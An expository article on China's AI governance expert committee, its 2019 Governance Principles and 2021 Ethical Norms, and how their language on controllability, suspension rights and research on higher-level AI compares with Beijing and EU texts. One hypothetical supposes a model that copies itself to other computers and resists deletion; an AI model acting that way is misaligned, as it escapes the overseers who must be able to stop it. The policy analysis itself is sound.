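# China's National AI Governance Expert Committee and Its Language on Long-Term AI Risk

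## What the committee is and who sits on it

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) is a group of Chinese academics and company executives who advise the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) on governing artificial intelligence. MOST set it up in early 2019 with seven members and chose Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as its chair. Its main products are two short texts, the Governance Principles of June 2019 and the Ethical Norms of September 2021. The Governance Principles call for continued research on the risks of "higher-level AI", meaning systems more advanced than those that existed at the time. The Ethical Norms call for people to keep control of AI systems.

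The committee's English name varies. The one above comes from the Washington think tank New America's *Translation* (2019) of the Governance Principles. The state broadcaster CGTN used "National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence". Its reporter Liu, in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019), also called the committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government", which overstates its standing. China has no such branch, and the committee sits several levels below the country's leaders.

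### Party, State Council and ministries

Two parallel hierarchies, the Communist Party and the state, govern China. The Party decides the political direction. Its Central Committee, a few hundred senior officials, meets about once a year, and between meetings the Politburo, some two dozen people under General Secretary Xi Jinping, makes the decisions. The State Council, the cabinet headed by the premier, turns the Party's line into national plans and regulations. The ministries sit below it, each with its own field and budget, and no ministry can give orders to another of equal rank. The hierarchies share personnel. Wang Zhigang, the minister of science and technology when the committee began, held the top Party post in the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) before he became minister in March 2018.

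China's top leaders were considering AI before the committee existed. The Politburo held a study session on it on 31 October 2018, with a lecture by Peking University professor Gao Wen, according to Pingjing Yang's lecture slides, *Ethical A.I. in China*.

An expert committee under a ministry can study a question, consult companies and researchers, draft a text and advise officials, but it cannot pass a regulation, license a product or fine anyone. It publishes soft law, which is official guidance that carries no penalties. The effect of this guidance depends on whether companies choose to follow it and whether officials with those powers take it up. In a June 2020 interview reported in *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* (Dou, 2020), Xue said that more AI companies had released internal policies based on the principles. He also wanted firms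 to collect less user data and protect it better, though he could not order them to.

Officials can give such a text more weight. In 2019 Zeng Yi, a committee member, told Liu to expect "more concrete ways" of applying the principles in the AI pilot zones in Beijing and Shanghai. The committee itself cannot require anyone to follow its texts. By contrast, Yang points out that the whole government has to follow the opinion on the ethics of science and technology that the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued in March 2022.

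### From the 2017 plan to the committee

The committee grew out of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council released on 20 July 2017. The plan's best-known goal is to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Chinese technology giants had invested in AI well before the plan, but Triolo and Goodrich (2018) wrote in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that the bureaucracy had now begun to back a far broader effort.

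Most of the plan concerns research and industry, but the State Council also set a timetable for rules. It wanted the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020. By 2025 it expected an initial body of AI law and the ability to assess and control AI security, and by 2030 a more comprehensive legal and ethical system. To meet these goals, it ordered research on legal, ethical and social issues, including who bears civil and criminal responsibility when AI is involved. It also asked for more study of problems that all countries share, such as "robot alienation". The plan does not define the phrase, which suggests machines that become estranged from human purposes. Among the effects of AI generally, the State Council gave priority to employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

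The plan's last chapter sets out a chain of command with the Party leadership and the State Council at the top. Below them, a "leading small group" of senior officials coordinates across ministries and oversees the work, and an office within MOST carries out the plan from day to day. The chapter also provides for an AI Strategy Advisory Committee. It does not mention a governance committee, although Yang traces the idea of one to the plan. The State Council ordered the study of law and ethics, and officials at a lower level later decided to give that work to a separate body.

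The New Generation AI Development Plan Promotion Office founded the committee, according to the notice that accompanied the Chinese text of the principles, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, 2019). Ben Murphy, who leads translation at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the office as a group of representatives from 15 ministries and commissions, set up in November 2017. Most other accounts credit the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) with founding the committee, including *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), a survey that committee member Huang Tiejun co-wrote. The two versions are largely compatible, since the 2017 plan placed the implementing office inside MOST. Because other ministries have seats in the office, the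 committee's origins are slightly broader than MOST alone, but this does not mean that all 15 bodies approve what it writes. The members issued the principles in the committee's own name.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) treated the committee as its own work. In an October 2019 speech, Li Meng, then a vice minister, listed it among the ministry's steps to carry out the 2017 plan, alongside 15 open innovation platforms and six pilot zones. The news site Huanqiu covered the speech in *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019).

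The committee probably dates from 15 February 2019. According to Yang's chronology, Xue became its head that day and its members first met on 26 March. The two dates explain why Liu gives February as the founding date, while New America and Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019), a report on a speech by Wang Zhigang, give March. Murphy's research also supports the earlier date, because the Promotion Office held its annual work conference on 15 February and MOST probably announced the committee there.

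Between those two days, on 8 March, Wang told reporters at the national legislature that AI was developing faster than law, ethics and public governance. He promised research for new laws and more cooperation with other countries (China Daily, 2019). The committee's task is similar. According to Xue, as relayed by New America, MOST wanted it to research policy recommendations for AI governance and identify areas for international cooperation. Zhang (2019), in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, described the committee's subject as the impact of AI on laws, ethics and society. The work is advisory, and in the first year most of it went into drafting the principles.

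### The seven founding members

New America published the list of members in June 2019 with their employers at the time.

| Member | Employer in June 2019 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan (薛澜), chair | Tsinghua University | Public policy |
| Li Renhan (李仁涵) | Shanghai University | AI law and standards |
| Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) | Peking University | Computer science |
| Gao Qiqi (高奇琦) | East China University of Political Science and Law | Political science |
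| Zeng Yi (曾毅) | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Brain-inspired AI and AI ethics |
| Zhou Bowen (周伯文) | JD.com | Online retail |
| Yin Qi (印奇) | Megvii Technology | Facial recognition |

Five of the seven came from universities or the state's academy of sciences and two from companies, so the committee's guidance also applied to businesses that employed its members. No serving official was on the list, though Li Meng attended the first meeting for MOST. Yang writes that Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist, also attended. Lee was not a member, and New America describes him as an outside contributor who reportedly sent written recommendations.

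Xue earned his doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991 and returned to China in 1996 to teach at Tsinghua. His research subjects include crisis management. He was already dean of Schwarzman College, an international graduate school at Tsinghua, when the committee began. According to the newsletter Pekingnology, he still held that post in the summer of 2026 and was also dean of the university's Institute for AI International Governance. His Tsinghua profile lists him as the committee's chair and as a counsellor of the State Council, an advisory position. He can therefore advise the cabinet separately from the committee, so when officials listen to him, it is hard to know in which capacity.

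BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page from Zeng's research project, lists him as a committee member from 2019, with no end date. It also lists him on the AI board of the national committee on science and technology ethics from 2020, and on advisory bodies of the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization. He directs a research centre on AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and held that post in June 2025, when China Daily (2025) reported on a seminar he led about global AI safety.

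Yin has moved closest to the development of advanced models. He co-founded Megvii, and in 2024 he became chairman of Qianli Technology, a company in the car industry. On 26 January 2026 he also became chairman of StepFun, a Shanghai developer of large language models, where he is responsible for overall strategy and technical direction, according to Gasgoo's *Yin Qi Appointed Chairman of StepFun*. StepFun announced USD719 million in new funding the same day, some of it from state-owned investors, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Firm Stepfun Raises USD719 Mln for Model Development*.

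Liu and New America place Li at Shanghai University in 2019, while Yang lists him at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He may have moved or held two posts. Gao was dean of the Institute of Political Science at his university when Dou spoke to him in June 2020. It is unclear whether MOST has added anyone to the committee since 2019.

### The larger committee of 2017

The governance committee is easy to confuse with the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee, which the State Council's plan had provided for and Wang Zhigang announced on 15 November 2017. Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering led the advisory committee, which had 27 members. Seventeen were academicians, the highest rank in Chinese science, including Pan and Gao Wen, who later lectured to the Politburo. Five members came from industry.

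It dealt with strategy for developing AI. Wang wanted advice on "major deployments", and one member, Min Wanli, told a newspaper that the job particularly concerned the growth of the AI industry. Murphy found press reports of only one further event that all the members attended, the work conference of 15 February 2019.

Xue is the only person on both lists. In 2017 he was one of two members whom the ministry listed only as professors, in a group made up mostly of scientists and engineers. Fifteen months later he was leading a separate committee on law and ethics, a quarter of the size. A Chinese source that mentions advice from "the AI expert committee" may mean either one, but only the smaller committee wrote the Governance Principles and the Ethical Norms.

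### Terms

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety, security, or both. Safety is the absence of accidents, and security is protection from attacks and threats, including threats to the state. If a medical AI recommends the wrong dose, that is a safety failure if the cause is a design flaw and a security failure if the cause is a hacker. New America's translators used "safe/secure" in the principles, and New America's *Translation* of a Chinese industry pledge has "secure/safe and controllable" for a stock phrase, *anquan kekong* (安全可控). CGTN chose "safety". "AI safety" in an English version of a Chinese document may therefore refer to protection from hackers or to social stability, and not necessarily to preventing machines from escaping human control.

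Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Chinese term is 通用人工智能, and some Chinese authors treat it as the same thing as "strong AI". *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft report on global AI governance from Alibaba and Xue's institute at Tsinghua University, equates the two and presents large language models as a sign of the leap towards them. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive task.

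An AI system is controllable (可控) if people can direct, check and stop it. Loss of control means they can no longer direct or stop it. Neither term depends on how intelligent the system is. People could lose control of a fairly simple trading program, and an AGI might stay controllable, so a call for controllable AI is not necessarily about superintelligence. Li Meng, by then a former vice minister, was more direct at a forum in Beijing in March 2026, where he spoke on the same panel as Xue. He said that people must resolutely prevent AI from developing the ability to escape human control, according to the China Development Research Foundation's summary of the discussion, *人工智能治理* (2026).

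## The 2019 Governance Principles and their clause on higher-level AI

The committee released the Governance Principles on 17 June 2019, less than twelve weeks after its members first met. The text has a short preamble and eight principles of a few sentences each. The passages most directly relevant to long-term risk are Principle V, on control, and the last sentence of Principle VIII, on higher-level AI.

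### How the committee drafted the text

According to the notice that accompanied the Chinese text, the drafters collected suggestions online, held repeated discussions among experts and consulted a range of parties. The Pakistani newspaper Technology Times reported that Zhang Xu, deputy director of the strategic planning department at MOST, described the same steps on the day of release and said that the principles had gained consensus. Neither account gives the number of suggestions or identifies who made them. New America names only one outside contributor, Kai-Fu Lee, and gives no details of his written recommendations, so they cannot be linked to any phrase in the final text.

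Prominent people in Chinese AI disagreed at the time about AI's distant future. In March 2019 Robin Li (Li Yanhong), the chief executive of the search company Baidu, submitted a proposal on AI ethics to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. He said that people need not worry about AI surpassing and dominating humans, because the technology had not reached that stage and never would, according to China Daily's *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (2019). Meanwhile, committee member Zeng Yi was leading work for a Beijing institute on another set of principles, which included superintelligence among the subjects for research.

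Officials endorsed the principles, but the text creates no legal duties. In his October 2019 speech, vice minister Li Meng said the principles showed China's "basic attitude" (基本态度) towards developing responsible AI, as Huanqiu reported. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, still ranked them as the most official formulation of the country's approach to AI ethics. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes them as "aspirational" in its entry *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The entry also lists them as enacted by the central government, which overstates the status of an advisory committee's text.

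### The eight principles

The preamble is addressed to all parties involved in AI development. It combines the aim of "healthy development", a phrase that Xi Jinping had also used in 2018, with the aim of keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable. The principles are:

1. **Harmony and friendliness** (和谐友好). AI should increase the common well-being of humanity and conform to human values. Its development should safeguard societal security and respect human rights.
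2. **Fairness and justice** (公平公正). Developers should remove bias and discrimination from data, algorithms and products.
3. **Inclusivity and sharing** (包容共享). AI should help the environment and poorer regions. Disadvantaged groups should get help to adapt, and no company should monopolise data or platforms.
4. **Respect for privacy** (尊重隐私). People have a right to know and to choose, and they should be able to withdraw permission to use their data.
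5. **Safe/secure and controllable** (安全可控).
6. **Shared responsibility** (共担责任). Developers and users should obey the law and tell people about possible risks.
7. **Open collaboration** (开放协作). Countries should work towards an international framework that respects each country's own principles.
8. **Agile governance** (敏捷治理).

Much of this resembles guidelines from other countries, but some familiar words have a different political meaning in China. According to MERICS, the reference to human rights does not imply support for liberal democratic values, and "societal security" implies stability and collective well-being as the Communist Party defines them. The term *anquan* in Principle V is similarly broad.

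### Principle V: control as a property to improve

Principle V first lists four properties that AI systems should "continuously improve" (不断提升): transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability. A transparent system is open to inspection, an explainable one gives results people can understand, and a reliable one consistently works as intended. The committee then sets four goals for systems to reach "gradually" (逐步): people should be able to audit them (可审核), supervise them (可监督), trace what they did (可追溯) and trust them (可信赖).

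If a program decides on loan applications, an auditor could examine how it treats different groups, a supervisor could watch its decisions as it makes them, and an investigator could find out which data led to a refusal after a complaint. This information helps people control the program, because they can hardly correct a fault they cannot see, but they could have all of it and still be unable to stop the program. The committee does not ask for an off switch, a right for people to take over, or limits on what a system may do alone. It added more on human control in the Ethical Norms, which it wrote to refine and implement the principles, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021).

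The words "continuously" and "gradually" also give companies a lot of leeway. A developer could sell a system that nobody can fully explain and still claim to follow Principle V, as long as it was working to make the system easier to explain.

In the rest of the principle, the committee asks for close attention to the *anquan* of AI systems, greater robustness and resistance to interference, and the capacity to assess and manage *anquan* risks. Of the two English translations, New America's is close to the Chinese here. The other, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), appeared under the committee's name on a China Daily site on the day of release. It weakens the four goals by making them comparative (systems should be "more traceable, trustworthy, and easier to audit and monitor"). It also strengthens the safety duty by replacing the request to pay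 close attention (高度关注) to *anquan* with a statement that safety "should be ensured".

### Principle VIII: research on future systems

Agile governance means making rules quickly and revising them as the technology changes. Most of Principle VIII fits this. The committee wants people to find and resolve risks promptly as AI develops, improve technical tools and management, and apply the principles throughout a product's life. In the last sentence, it asks for continued study of the risks of systems that did not exist in 2019, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humankind. A sentence in the Chinese government's 2023 *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative) ends in nearly the same way.

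The translators made different choices in this sentence:

| Chinese | Literal meaning | New America | Committee's English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 未来更高级人工智能 | future higher-level, or more advanced, AI | "increasingly advanced AI" | "higher level of AI in the future" |
| 潜在风险 | potential risks | "potential future risks" | "potential risks" |
| 持续开展研究和预判 | keep researching and judging in advance | "continue to research and anticipate" | "continuous research and foresight" |
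| 有利于人类 | beneficial to humankind | "beneficial to society" | "beneficial for human society" |

In the key phrase, 更 means "more" and 高级 means "advanced" or "of a high grade". The Chinese can mean a new stage of technology, as "higher-level" suggests, or gradual improvement, as "increasingly advanced" suggests. New America's translators also moved "future" from the AI to the risks, so an English reader could think that the committee meant the later effects of systems already in use. The committee's English version keeps "future" with the AI.

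New America translates 人类 as "society", which makes the sentence sound as if it is about social order, but the Chinese word means humankind as a whole. The difference is probably small, since the committee's own version uses "human society".

Neither the Chinese text nor the translations specify the "potential risks". They could include loss of control, but also unemployment, which MERICS lists among the long-term challenges that concern China's leaders. Zeng's comments about long-term risk on the day of release were similarly broad. He told China Daily that many AI scientists and engineers have no training in evaluating the long-term socioeconomic impacts of their work, and he called for more education. According to Technology Times, he also drew attention to the forecasting research in the principles, which he said could ensure that future AI benefits humanity, society and ecology. He clearly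 considered the last sentence important, but he did not mention machines escaping human control in these remarks.

### Five questions about the two clauses

Principle V and the last sentence of Principle VIII are hard to apply because the text gives little detail about who has to do what, and when.

| Question | Principle V | Last sentence of Principle VIII |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody in particular; the preamble covers all parties involved in AI development | Nobody in particular; the preamble covers all parties involved in AI development |
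| On what systems? | AI systems in general | Future higher-level AI, with no definition |
| When? | Continuously and gradually, with no dates | Continuously, with no dates |
| What triggers action? | Nothing specific | Nothing specific; there is no capability threshold or warning sign |
| What follows a breach? | No stated consequence | No stated consequence |

Official Chinese texts often leave out the subject of a sentence, so its absence here need not be an attempt to avoid responsibility. But without a named subject, MOST could treat Principle VIII as a reason to fund research, and an AI company could treat it as a reason to test its next model more carefully. If both did nothing, neither would clearly have broken the principle. Principle VI comes closest to assigning responsibility. It calls for an accountability mechanism that clarifies the responsibilities of developers, users and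 others, but leaves its design to someone else.

The committee had no power to impose penalties, but it could have recommended that a particular institute study higher-level AI, or suggested a date for a first report. The State Council had already set target years in its 2017 AI plan.

Principle VIII also calls for research without specifying how developers should act on the findings. Suppose a laboratory discovered that its next model could copy itself to other computers and resist deletion. Under the principle, the laboratory should study the risk and ensure that AI remains beneficial. The committee does not say whether the laboratory should stop training the model, inform the government or continue with extra safeguards.

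### Why higher-level AI is neither AGI nor superintelligence

The phrase 更高级人工智能 is most naturally read as meaning AI more advanced than that of 2019. Unlike the terms AGI and superintelligence, it does not compare machines with people, and a system could fit the description without being general. For example, a program that reads medical scans much better than its 2019 predecessors would fit, even if it could do nothing else.

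The phrase 更高级人工智能 ("higher-level AI") covers any AI more advanced than that of 2019, including AGI, superintelligence and many systems that are neither. The large language models of 2026 already qualify. It is less clear whether they still count as "future" AI or whether the clause now applies only to later systems. Translating the phrase as "AGI" or "superintelligence" would make the committee's request narrower and more dramatic than it is.

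More specific Chinese terms were available:

- Tse (2019), in *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, used 通用人工智能 for AGI in bilingual slides for a conference that January.
- In November 2019 the former diplomat Fu Ying said that humanity was still far from 超级人工智能, or "super AI", according to her *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (2020).
- Committee member Huang Tiejun was among the co-authors when Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi and colleagues (2021), in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, wrote about the security risks of 强人工智能 ("strong AI") and put "AGI" in brackets after the term.

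By February 2026, Zeng was discussing superintelligence by name with a commentator from the Party newspaper People's Daily, in an interview China Daily published as *Superintelligence development* (2026).

### The Beijing AI Principles

The clearest evidence that the drafters knew the specific terms comes from the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), usually called the Beijing AI Principles, which came out three weeks before the Governance Principles. The release date was 25 May 2019, although New America gives 28 May. Zeng was the lead drafter, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, led the release. According to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), the participants also included Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry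 league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

Seven of the document's 15 principles concern research and development, three concern use and five concern governance. The Governance Principles cover many of the same subjects, including controllability, bias, data monopolies and international cooperation. They do not mention the danger of a "malicious AI race", which the Beijing AI Principles sought to prevent through cooperation.

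The last Beijing principle, "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence" and recommends considering "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature. The last sentence of Principle VIII also starts with continuous research on potential risks and ends with the aim that AI should always be beneficial. The main difference is that it refers to "higher-level AI" instead of the three kinds of AI named in the Beijing text.

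Zeng worked on both texts, so the similarity is probably not a coincidence. He may have brought the idea to the committee, whose members then chose a more general phrase. He may have contributed to both drafts at the same time, or other members may have consulted the Beijing text when they wrote the sentence. The notice and the press reports from the release do not explain the wording.

Disagreement may explain the wording. The committee had seven members from different fields, and it consulted outsiders at a time when the head of Baidu was saying that AI would never surpass humans. People who disagree about whether AGI is possible can still agree that future systems will be more advanced and that someone should study their risks. The committee may also have been cautious, since a body that advises a ministry may avoid a term that makes it look as if the government expects superintelligence.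 Or the drafters may have wanted a phrase that would not go out of date, which would suit a principle about agile governance.

It is harder to argue that the terms were politically unacceptable, because BAAI, which according to MERICS had the backing of MOST and the Beijing city government, published a text with "Superintelligence" in it. The vaguer phrase also doesn't show that the committee thought AGI was unimportant or impossible. The members could have avoided the subject by leaving the sentence out, since Principle VIII would have made sense without it.

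The national Governance Principles are less specific than the Beijing AI Principles about the kind of AI, but firmer about research. The Beijing AI Principles say that research "should be encouraged", while the national text calls directly for it to continue. The stronger wording has little practical effect, however, because the national text names no responsible body and sets no deadline.

### The European guidelines of 2019

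The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI had a similar argument about AGI, which is on record. The group had 52 members from companies, universities and non-governmental organisations. One was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to CSER's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019). Like the Chinese committee, the group therefore included someone with a strong interest in the long-term risks of AI.

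In AI HLEG's draft guidelines of December 2018, a passage on "potential longer-term concerns" discusses AGI that improves itself without supervision, where each system could build a more powerful successor. The experts warned that these systems might lose their alignment with human values even if the original designers had built those values in carefully. They considered the probability possibly very low but the potential harm very high, and recommended investing in research to reduce the uncertainty. They also reported that the passage was "highly controversial" among them and that they could not agree on how much concern it deserved. The Chinese committee may have had the same dispute, but it published nothing comparable about its discussions.

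The group received more than 500 comments on the draft and presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). None of the seven requirements in them is specifically about future, more advanced AI. On present systems, however, the Europeans were more precise. Their requirement on human oversight includes three arrangements:

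- human-in-the-loop, in which a person takes part in the system's decisions
- human-on-the-loop, in which a person monitors the system and can intervene
- human-in-command, in which people oversee the system as a whole and decide whether to use it

The EU's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI called for a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. Companies could try out an assessment list from June to December 2019, and a revised version followed in July 2020. Like China's Governance Principles, the guidelines carried no penalties, but developers who wanted to follow them could check their work against the list.

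In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne argue that the two texts differ more deeply, in that the Europeans set conditions AI must meet while the Chinese committee described an ideal to work towards. For example, they contrast the European demand for transparency with the Chinese phrase "continuously improve". That is a fair account of Principle V, but their example about fairness is weaker. They point out that the committee wanted to eliminate prejudice only "as much as possible", but those words come from its English version. In the Chinese text, the committee asks for the elimination of bias and discrimination without that qualifier.

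They also write that the Chinese approach to AI ethics is concerned with what AI is doing, not with what it might become. This describes most of the Governance Principles, which deal with data, products and companies that already exist. In the last sentence of Principle VIII, however, the committee asked for research on what AI might become. It put this request in the principles themselves, while the European experts discussed AGI in a separate section on disputed concerns.

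## The 2021 Ethical Norms and what they mean by human control

The committee released the Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. The text is longer than the Governance Principles of 2019 and looks more like a regulation, with 25 numbered articles in six chapters. The notice on the ministry's website lists privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness as public concerns that the drafters took into account, but does not mention loss of control.

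Xue Lan gave a practical reason for the norms in an undated interview with Tsinghua University. If people ignore the small problems of a new technology, he said, these can build up until the whole of society opposes it and its development stalls. He wanted the norms to give companies a clear standard and government departments a useful guide. Shen pointed out in *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* that the norms came out while Beijing was trying to curb the influence of large technology companies.

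### Six norms for four kinds of activity

Article 3 contains six basic norms for all AI activities, covering human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, responsibility, and ethical literacy. Under responsibility, the committee states that humans are always ultimately responsible, so a company cannot blame its software for harm. Under ethical literacy, it asks people neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks.

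The committee then sets 18 more specific requirements for four kinds of activity:

- Management (Articles 5 to 9) includes planning, policy, regulation, technical standards, the allocation of resources and supervision.
- Research and development (Articles 10 to 13) includes scientific research and the creation of products.
- Supply (Articles 14 to 17) includes producing, operating and selling AI products and services.
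- Use (Articles 18 to 22) includes buying, consuming and operating them.

The chapter on management applies to officials as well as companies. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the document as primarily for the private sector, but in Article 7 the committee asks those who manage AI to define the limits of their own power and to respect people's privacy, freedom and dignity.

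### The norm on control, phrase by phrase

The fourth basic norm, titled 可控可信 ("controllable and trustworthy"), is a single sentence in five parts. In 2019 the committee had paired controllability with *anquan* (safety or security), a word that appears beside privacy in the third norm of the 2021 document.

The sentence begins with people's full power to make their own decisions (充分自主决策权). The committee gives this power to 人类, which means humans or humankind, rather than to "users" or "citizens". This wording could mean that people in general should decide instead of machines, or that each person should have a say in decisions that affect them. The next three parts fit the second reading better, since turning down a service is something an individual does.

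Under the 2021 Ethical Norms, people have the right to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides. A bank customer, for instance, could ask for a human adviser instead. People also have the right to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time, and the committee does not require them to give a reason.

The right to suspend an AI system at any time goes further, because stopping a system affects everyone who relies on it. Translators disagree about the verb. AGORA's English text has "suspend", Shen chose "discontinue", and CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) has "terminate". The Chinese verb is 中止, which means to break off something that may later resume, so "suspend" is the best translation. Another verb, 终止, is pronounced the same way but means to end something for good. The committee gave people a right to pause a system and did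 not mention deleting it or retiring it permanently.

The sentence ends by demanding that AI always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下), a phrase that China's leadership later used too. AGORA's version says "meaningful human control", but "meaningful" is not in the Chinese. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it usually means that the person in charge understands the situation and has a real chance to intervene. Without "meaningful", a clerk who approves each of a program's recommendations within two seconds could arguably count as being in control.

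### What the rights would require in a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys software for its emergency department. Patients answer questions on a screen, a nurse adds their pulse and blood pressure, and the program ranks everyone in the waiting room by urgency. The committee does not discuss such a case, but its norm would plausibly require the following:

| Norm | The developer | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
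| Right to decline | Lets nurses enter a patient's urgency by hand | Tells patients about the software and offers a nurse's assessment |
| Right to withdraw | Puts a clear exit on every screen and saves the answers for the nurse | Has a nurse available to take over |
| Right to suspend | Builds a stop control that works even if the company's servers fail, and keeps the current queue readable | Decides who may stop the program and practises working without it |
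| Human control | Shows the reasons for each ranking and lets staff change it | Puts a named person in charge of checking the rankings |

Several later articles support these duties. The committee tells suppliers in Article 16 to inform users that a product contains AI, state its limits and provide a simple way to choose or leave the "AI mode". It tells users in Article 19 to respect other people's right not to use AI. Because "use" includes buying, operating and consuming, the hospital, the nurse and the patient are all users. The hospital can therefore claim rights against the developer, and it owes some of the same rights to its patients.

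The right to decline is harder to provide than it appears. An unconscious patient cannot choose, and a patient who refuses the software still needs a place in the same queue. The nurse's judgement and the program's score therefore have to be comparable, or people might wait longer as a penalty for declining.

The committee does not say which "people" should have the power to suspend a system. Letting any patient switch off the program for the whole department would be dangerous, so the hospital would probably give that power to a senior nurse or doctor. Article 17 comes closest to addressing this. In it, the committee asks suppliers to prepare for emergencies, plan compensation for losses, monitor their systems and be ready to help "relevant entities" (相关主体) intervene in accordance with laws and regulations. Article 3, however, does not make the right to suspend conditional on a legal basis.

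The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had already given more specific advice. It issued guidelines on the ethical risks of AI on 5 January 2021, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The guidelines included failsafe mechanisms with manual intervention and advised against using AI as the sole basis for decisions about health, as Freshfields' *China “standardises” AI ethics* explains. Under that advice, the program could suggest a ranking but should not settle the order of patients alone. These guidelines were voluntary too. They came out more than eight months before the Ethical Norms, so the Norms were not China's first official guidelines on AI ethics, although Shen's headline suggests they were.

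TC260 returned to the subject in May 2026 with new guidelines under which service providers should guarantee a right to opt out and set up emergency intervention, according to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). The lawyer Barbara Li writes in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that providers must introduce "compulsory human oversight" in high-risk settings such as healthcare. "Compulsory" overstates the document's legal status, because TC260 describes it as a reference text, according to Jiang and Shi's *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (2026).

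### From "gradually" to "always"

In 2019 the committee had asked for systems that became more controllable over time. The 2021 norm demands control at every moment. Its answers to the five questions asked of the earlier clauses are as follows:

| Question | Norm on control (2021) | Change since Principle V (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI | Four groups named, but still no particular body |
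| On what systems? | AI in general, with no definition | None |
| When? | "At any time" for withdrawal and suspension, "always" for control | No longer only gradual |
| What triggers action? | A person's decision to decline, withdraw or suspend; no capability threshold or warning sign | People can now trigger action themselves |
| What follows a breach? | No stated consequence | None |

The biggest change is that the 2021 norms let people leave or stop an AI system without having to prove that it is faulty. A patient could use this right to leave an AI screening program, for example. The committee's 2019 principles gave people a right to choose in connection with their personal data, but no right to leave or stop an AI system.

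Article 12, which covers research and development, keeps the older, softer language and requires developers to reach its six goals only "gradually". Four of the goals come from Principle V. The committee added two more, that systems should become predictable (可预测) and verifiable (可验证), so that someone can check whether they meet their specifications. It also added understandability to the properties that developers should improve.

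Article 12 is hard to reconcile with the word "always" in Article 3. Like Principle V, it lets companies develop a model whose behaviour they cannot yet predict, and it is doubtful that people fully control such a model. One way to reconcile the articles is to treat control as the ability to intervene, which a company needs from the start, and predictability as a quality that may take years to achieve. The committee does not say whether it intended this reading.

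### What replaced the clause on higher-level AI

The Ethical Norms do not contain the phrase "future higher-level AI" (未来更高级人工智能) or any other term for systems more advanced than those of 2021, such as AGI, strong AI or superintelligence. The closest passage is Article 8, in the chapter on management.

In this article, the committee asks for stronger study and assessment of the potential risks of AI development. It keeps the words "potential risks" (潜在风险) from 2019 but applies them to AI development in general. It also adds practical steps for those who manage AI, who should monitor and evaluate risks promptly, set up an effective early warning mechanism, and improve their ability to control and deal with "ethical risks". The article begins with "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), an official Chinese expression for preparing for the worst case.

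Article 8 is more useful than the 2019 clause for dangers that are already visible. A warning mechanism could alert a ministry when several hospitals report the same dangerous error in their triage software, which research alone would not do. The article is weaker for systems that do not exist yet, because nobody can monitor a model that no company has trained. An early warning also needs a measurable sign, a threshold for raising the alarm and someone who has to respond, and the committee specifies none of these.

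The 2019 request for research applied to everyone involved in AI development. Article 8 is in the management chapter, so it applies mainly to those who plan, fund and supervise AI. A separate chapter for researchers asks them to review their own work and avoid unethical projects, but it does not ask them to forecast what more capable models might do.

The omission does not cancel the 2019 clause, because the committee did not withdraw any of the Governance Principles. It may have considered research on systems far in the future unsuitable for a text about the daily conduct of managers, suppliers and users. The committee also warns against exaggeration several times in the norms. In Article 5, for example, it asks policymakers to recognise both the potential and the limits of AI and to stay close to reality. Still, a company that read only the 2021 text would find no request to study future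 systems.

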